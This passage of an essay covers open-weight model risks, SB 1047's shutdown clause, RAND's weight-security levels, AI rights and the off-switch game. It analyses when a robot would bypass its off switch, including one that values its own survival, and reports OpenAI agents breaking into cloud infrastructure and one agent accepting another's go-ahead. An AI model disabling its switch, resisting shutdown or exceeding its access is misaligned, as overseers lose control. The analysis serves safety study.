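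OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so by the same arithmetic an open model would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI says that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. A developer could also decide not to release the weights of a dangerous model.

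People without a data centre have to wait longer for a model that matches the best AI. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card caught up within a year. This delay applies to the household robot and to most users of altered models. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries were models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. A few months is useful if people install the repairs promptly. In a test that Epoch AI published at the end of October, GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A defence against biological weapons would take much longer to prepare than a browser update, since four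 months is hardly enough to develop a vaccine and far too short to distribute one.

### California's shutdown clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which came close to becoming law, would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train.

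Developers of open models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. If the law required them to, they could comply only by not releasing weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that programmers would be reluctant to build on downloaded models if somebody might later delete them.

Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty in stages. The summary attached to an early draft from the California Legislature referred to a full shutdown of the model, without limiting this to particular copies. By late June 2024, according to the software company Lumenova AI (2024), the definition covered models in the possession of the developer or of whoever operated a large computing cluster. The final bill covers only training and those copies and altered versions "controlled by a developer". According to an unsigned guide to the bill, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section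 Summary*, this means that once a developer has released the weights, the duty doesn't apply to copies that other people use.

The amendment met the objection, so Li's August article was out of date on that point. But it also left the off switch where it was least needed, because companies that host their models can already turn them off and have commercial reasons to be able to. The amendment was in effect an acknowledgment that nobody can turn off the copies outside the developer's control.

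Developers remained responsible for altered copies, however. The bill prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or an altered version would cause a catastrophe, such as a mass poisoning or a cyberattack with $500 million of damage. Developers had to test for what others might do to the model after release. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties of their own, and removing safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that. So the main protection against altered models was the developer's decision before release, because the developer has no choice afterward.

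Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could prove just as dangerous. He had a point about open models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of early 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations. That is about a seventeenth of the bill's threshold, so the original shutdown clause would not have applied to it even if the clause had survived. A law that Newsom signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but has no shutdown clause.

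### How the EU treats open models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, with fewer requirements for open ones. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and information about its design, don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly, so a licence that requires very large companies to ask for permission, as Llama's does, doesn't qualify.

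The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. The threshold is a tenth of California's, but Kimi K2.5 is below it, as is gpt-oss-120b at an estimated 4.9 × 10^24. The largest new models, such as Kimi K3, may well be above it, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

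The Act allows the Commission to demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model. This power is effective for hosted models, but the developer of an open-weight model could only take down its own page and ask others to do the same. Meta had little success with such requests in 2023. People who modify models are also mostly outside these rules, because the Commission's guidelines generally give them a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

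### The case for openness

Much of what outsiders know about safeguards comes from open models. TAR's developers had published the model and the code, so Qi and colleagues could discover that its results were fragile. TamperBench could compare 21 models because anyone could download them. By contrast, most of the figures on Anthropic's classifiers come from Anthropic. AISI says some of its own safety research needs access to weights.

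Outsiders can inspect a model without a public release if the developer gives the weights to a few trusted researchers. But the developer then chooses its own critics, and the weights may not stay restricted for long, as LLaMA's leak after a week suggests.

Open models also have practical advantages. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and can adapt it to its work. The provider cannot change or discontinue the hospital's copy, because a released model cannot be recalled. Open models can also be cheap. AISI estimates that one long hacking test cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open.

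Some defenders of openness are more worried about power than about price. The developer of a program that removes safeguards told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what AI may say. He thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their position will become permanent. This concern is serious, and operating licences for AI chips would make it more so. Open weights only partly address it, because running the largest open models still takes a data centre and a few companies decide whether to release the next one. The argument is also stronger for open weights in general than for releasing a model that could help one person start an epidemic.

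Another argument is that a release should be judged by how much it adds to existing dangers. If a chatbot explains something that is in every chemistry textbook, removing its safeguards makes nobody less safe. SB 1047 reflected this argument by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. According to the guide to the bill, judges would often ask whether the culprit could have done the same without the model.

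This is the right comparison for a single release, and it gives reason to discount many alarming demonstrations in which an altered model repeats something from the internet. It works less well for models that act. In AISI's simulation, GLM-5.2 carried out the first steps of an attack on a company's network, which a textbook on hacking can't do.

The comparison also has a weakness when developers use it repeatedly, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Suppose each new open model increases the chance of some disaster by 5% over the model before it. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the chance is 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times what it was. Since nobody can withdraw the earlier models, a regulator who objects at the tenth release can prevent only the last increase.

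## Protecting machines from people, and the conflict with human control

People may want to protect an AI system because a thief could use it to harm others. They may also want to protect it for its own sake, in case it has interests that mistreatment would damage. The first reason justifies security measures that the owner can override, but the second might justify protecting the system from its owner as well.

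### Stealing a model's weights

A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model avoids the cost of training it and can run it without the provider's classifiers. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while generating a thousand tokens with a model of that kind costs less than half a cent. Both figures come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on how weights could be stolen and how to prevent it.

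RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack methods in nine groups. A thief might bribe an employee, exploit an outdated program, find a badly protected spare copy, or plug in a $180 USB cable that lets him control a computer remotely. The list also includes armed break-ins and a military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets of some kind. Strong protection against one method does little against the others, since a thief who can bribe an administrator doesn't need to break encryption.

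RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | A narrow software interface to the weights, two independent layers of security |
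| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at level 4 relies on a model being much larger than its answers. If the hardware let out one megabyte a second, it could send over 100,000 words of text each second, but copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would take about 16 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

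In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some believed the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority.

Most of these measures concern buildings, networks and staff, so a module inside the AI system can provide only part of the protection. The measure closest to such a module is a device that RAND wants somebody to develop for level 5. It would resemble the hardware that banks use to guard encryption keys, but with an interface designed for AI. Like the key safe in Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's scheme, it would presumably let people use what it holds but not copy it.

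None of this helps with an open-weight model. RAND excludes such models because securing particular copies has no value once anybody can download another.

### Where developers stand

Developers disclose little about which level they have reached. In a later study of how to protect research ideas, RAND wrote only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

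Version 3.4 of Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect in July 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on version 3, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic's security must now cover insiders. He adds that Anthropic recommends RAND's level 4 for the industry, with protection even against a company's own chief executive. This recommendation doesn't show that Anthropic has reached that level itself. The company leaves some details out of the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid informing attackers. That is sensible, but it means outsiders have to take much of the company's security on trust.

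Google DeepMind has also expressed its security recommendations in terms of RAND's levels. For OpenAI, the best public evidence of its security is the July 2026 incident, when its own agents also broke into part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI has not reported that the agents took any weights, and the systems that store weights may be better protected. But the agents started inside OpenAI's systems, and level 3 is supposed to withstand insiders.

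### Children and a robot in a shopping centre

Robots in public places face cruder attacks. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), a field study by Dražen Brščić and colleagues, describes children in a Japanese shopping centre who repeatedly blocked a robot's path and insulted it. Some kicked or punched it.

The researchers responded by programming the robot to leave early. They built a statistical model of when abuse occurred, based on factors such as how long children had been with the robot, how many people were nearby and how tall those people were. The robot compared possible routes using a simulation of how pedestrians move. When the risk of abuse was high, it headed for busier places or for taller people, who were probably adults. In trials in the shopping centre, this reduced the abuse.

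A robot can defend itself by moving away, which injures nobody. But a robot that leaves whenever small children gather round is less useful, because it also leaves the well-behaved ones. It reacts to circumstances in which attacks are common, without identifying an attacker.

In a related study, researchers interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused the robot. Most said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing, and about half believed the robot could perceive the abuse. A robot that cried out as if in pain might therefore encourage some children to continue.

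### Letting a model end a conversation

Damage to a shopping-centre robot is a loss to its owner, but in August 2025 Anthropic introduced a safeguard that it justified mainly by the possible interests of the machine itself. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) explains that the two models could now end chats in its consumer apps when a user was persistently abusive or kept making harmful requests.

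Anthropic said it was "highly uncertain" whether its models had any moral status, now or in the future. It argued that the possibility justifies some precautions with little downside, such as giving a model a way out of a distressing conversation. Accepting this argument doesn't require believing that Claude can suffer, only that the chance isn't negligible.

The precaution certainly causes little disruption. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes it as a last resort after several refusals, though a model may also end a chat if the user asks. The Decoder's reporter tried to provoke a model into ending the chat, but it kept responding. According to *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic*, the user can immediately start a new conversation or resume from an earlier message. The models are not supposed to end a chat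 with someone who shows signs of self-harm or is in urgent danger.

These limits make the feature weak protection for the model, since a determined abuser can open another chat. They also mean the feature barely reduces human control.

The evidence that Claude has anything to protect is weak. Anthropic pointed to pre-release tests in which Claude showed a strong aversion to harmful tasks. But Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such tasks, so one would expect this behaviour whether or not the model feels anything.

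Many people are nevertheless willing to protect machines that have feelings. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of American adults for the Sentience Institute in 2023. They found that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on building it. One in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient. The survey predates Anthropic's decision and is little evidence of support for protecting the chatbots people use today, but it suggests that much of the public would rather prevent sentient AI from being built than give it rights.

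### Whether machines should have rights

Yampolskiy and Fox also argue for avoiding the problem, by building intelligent machines as tools that don't desire freedom or social status and don't feel pain. Such machines would have none of the features that give people rights, so nobody would wrong them by switching them off. They ask what human purpose machines with those features would serve.

They also object on political grounds that software is easy to copy, so equal rights for copies would break institutions that rely on counting people. If each copy of a model had a vote, somebody who could afford to run 10,000 copies could outvote a town. They also advise against making machines look very human, because people might then demand rights for things that don't need them.

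The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, takes the opposite position. In *AIShield*, Bach, Berleant and Potapov write that people must treat human-level AI systems as having equal rights and not as slaves. Their reason is largely self-interested: if people deny rights to machines, the machines will be less inclined to grant rights to people once they become more capable. *AIShield* also recommends checking advanced systems often for signs of self-awareness, and treating animals better to set an example.

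The two sides disagree less than it seems. Yampolskiy and Fox oppose rights for machines that lack the relevant features, but they accept that an AI modelled on the human mind might suffer, and that some experiments on it would then be unethical. Bach and colleagues mainly discuss what to do if somebody creates a self-aware machine by accident. A person could consistently try to avoid building such a machine and still treat one decently if it appeared.

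The argument from self-interest is the weakest part of the Lifeboat position. It assumes that a superior machine would return a favour or resent an injury, as a person might. But in the same document, Bach and colleagues say that human emotions and drives are not intrinsic to intelligence and that designers are unlikely to include them. Yampolskiy and Fox point out that an AI far more powerful than people would need nothing they could offer. If a machine can suffer, that is a better reason to treat it well than the hope of a reward.

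Equal rights would also have serious consequences for security. If an AI system had the same protection people have against being killed or having their minds altered, a developer who discovered that it was dangerous might have no right to shut it down or retrain it. Protection from cruelty, such as letting the system leave an abusive chat, would not take away that right.

### Resisting tampering and resisting correction

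A module can obstruct a machine's rightful owner even if nobody thinks the machine has rights. Suppose the household robot's model has a safeguard, trained into its weights, that stops it from handing over strong painkillers. If the elderly man it looks after falls ill and his doctor prescribes morphine, the owner has to weaken the safeguard before the robot will bring the medicine. A thief who wanted the morphine would make the same change, so a safeguard that resists fine-tuning obstructs both the owner and the thief.

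A hosted model's provider can check who is asking, and secure hardware can require an authorised signature, but both methods can also lock out legitimate users. RAND's level 5, for example, allows no backup means of access if somebody loses a key, because a thief could use the backup too. If a robot had the same policy, its owner could become unable to repair it if they lost a password or the manufacturer went bankrupt.

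Machines that actively protect themselves raise the same difficulty. The shopping-centre robot moves away from groups of small children when no adults are near. If the robot had trapped a boy's foot and his sister were trying to reach the stop button, the situation would look much the same to the robot. Asimov's third law deals with such cases by ranking the robot's safety below that of people, but the robot still has to recognise what is happening.

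When a household robot runs on an open-weight model, its owner may be both the person it is supposed to protect and the attacker best placed to remove its safeguards. A security module that lets the owner override it can also be overridden by anyone else with a copy, while one that resists the owner overrules them in their own home.

Such a module would probably obstruct owners more than attackers. Determined attackers usually get past trained safeguards, but an owner who needs to make an ordinary repair is much more likely to give up.

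### The off-switch game

It would be better if the machine accepted correction because its own goal gave it a reason to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when it would have one. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it is unsure what U is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. The expected result is E[U], the average value of the action given what the robot believes.
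- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. Its incentive to wait is therefore

Δ = (expected value of waiting) − (the larger of E[U] and 0).

Suppose the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. A reliable human allows the good action and stops the bad one. A less reliable human chooses wrongly 20% of the time in either case.

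| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a reliable human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Waits for a human who errs 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 | 3.2 |

Waiting is the robot's best choice with either human. The robot has no reason to disable its switch, because doing so has an expected loss. Switching itself off would be better than waiting only if the human were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

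A more confident robot behaves differently. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5. Waiting for the reliable human is worth 9.5, which is still better. But waiting for the human who errs 20% of the time is worth only

0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4.

This robot estimates that it serves the human better by ignoring the switch. Its estimate could be wrong, and people especially need to be able to stop an overconfident robot.

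A flat error rate is harsher than the model of human error in the original paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If we choose β so that the human wrongly blocks the +10 action 20% of the time, she lets the −20 action through only once in 17 times. In the original example, where the action is good with probability 0.6, waiting for her is then worth about 4.3 instead of 3.2.

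They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is uncertain and her permission depends on the action's value, and less if it strongly favors or opposes the action and expects her to overrule it often.

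### When waiting gains the machine nothing

A robot that is certain about U learns nothing from the human's decision. Waiting for that decision is only as good as the robot's own best choice if she is perfectly reliable, and worse if she might make a mistake.

Waiting is also useless if the human's decision has nothing to do with U, for example if she presses the switch at random. The robot can then always do at least as well by acting on its own estimate of U.

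Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch, because the car has fairly clear information about what it should do, and the toddler would not understand a fault or know how to respond to it.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A robot that has no idea what its owner wants can't identify a useful action to propose. In the paper's simulations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot less valuable, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot's uncertainty should match the evidence, which is hard to arrange in a system whose beliefs nobody can inspect.

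Later researchers have questioned how the game treats human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rebuilt it in a more formal framework and noted the same problem with a robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the 2017 version represents an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst result, though most people who press the wrong button are confused or in a hurry.

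The assumption about the robot's goal matters more for security modules. The robot's goal in the game is whatever is best for the human, but today's models have no such goal written into them. Suppose the robot also cared about its own survival and counted being switched off as a loss of c. In the original example, waiting for the reliable human would then be worth 6 − 0.4c, and the robot would do better to act at once if c were more than 20. With the human who errs 20% of the time, the threshold would be about 12. Yampolskiy and Fox warn against making survival one of a machine's final goals, and this example shows how such a goal might lead even a machine that also cares about people to disable its switch.

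The game also leaves out attackers who change the model's goal. A willingness to be corrected doesn't protect a model from someone who retrains it, just as Gandhi's preference for peace wouldn't protect him from someone who could change that preference.

### When the machine knows things that the person doesn't

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid the switch even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

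In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

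Suppose the assistant always asks before it runs the code. On version 1.0 she should refuse, because the average result is −1. On version 2.0 she should agree, because the average is +2. The plan as a whole is worth

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. The plan is worth

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

So under the best plan, the assistant bypasses her half the time. The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She could then allow only the combinations that work, and always asking would be worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human without loss.

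Partial remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the human more information, or the machine less, makes the machine defer less often. Adding a limited communication channel between them can have the same effect. A household robot that could only flash a warning light before it served the tea might therefore be more likely to act on its own than one with no light. This is only a possibility, because the results concern ideal players who make a single decision.

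### Who should be able to override the machine

The game suggests that the power to override the machine should belong to people whose decisions depend on whether the action is good. They need to understand the situation, and the machine needs a reliable way to recognise them. The OpenAI agent that paused during the Hugging Face breach accepted a go-ahead from another agent, which had no authority to give one.

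Stopping a machine should usually require less authority than changing it. In the earlier example, the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Suppose several people watch the robot, and each independently errs 20% of the time.

| Who can stop the robot | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 20% | 3.2 |
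| Either of two people | 64% | 4% | 3.5 |
| Two people, only if they agree | 96% | 36% | 2.9 |
| Any of three people | 51% | 1% | 3.0 |
| A majority of three | 90% | 10% | 4.5 |

Majority voting works best, but there may be no time for a vote when a robot arm is moving towards somebody. In an emergency, either of two people should be able to stop the machine alone. Letting a third person do so lowers the value, because the group then blocks nearly half of the good actions. If the possible harm were much greater than 20, it would make sense to let more people stop the machine.

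All of this assumes that stopping is safe. A robot that goes limp while lifting the elderly man out of his chair will drop him. Its stop button should make it set him down first, and a fast-moving car needs to pull over before it switches off.

Removing a safeguard is different, because the person who wants it removed may not be the one at risk. If a daughter buys the robot for her father, she may own it, but he is the one it could injure. She shouldn't be able to raise the limit on its grip force without his agreement, and requiring a technician's approval as well would be reasonable. Anyone in the room should still be able to stop the robot.

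If a safeguard protects strangers, such as by keeping a model from helping someone start an epidemic, the household shouldn't be able to remove it. The power to remove it would have to belong to a body that answers to the public, with its keys divided among independent holders. But that body can enforce its decisions only through a hosting provider or secure hardware, so whoever has the model on an ordinary computer still decides whether to keep the safeguard.
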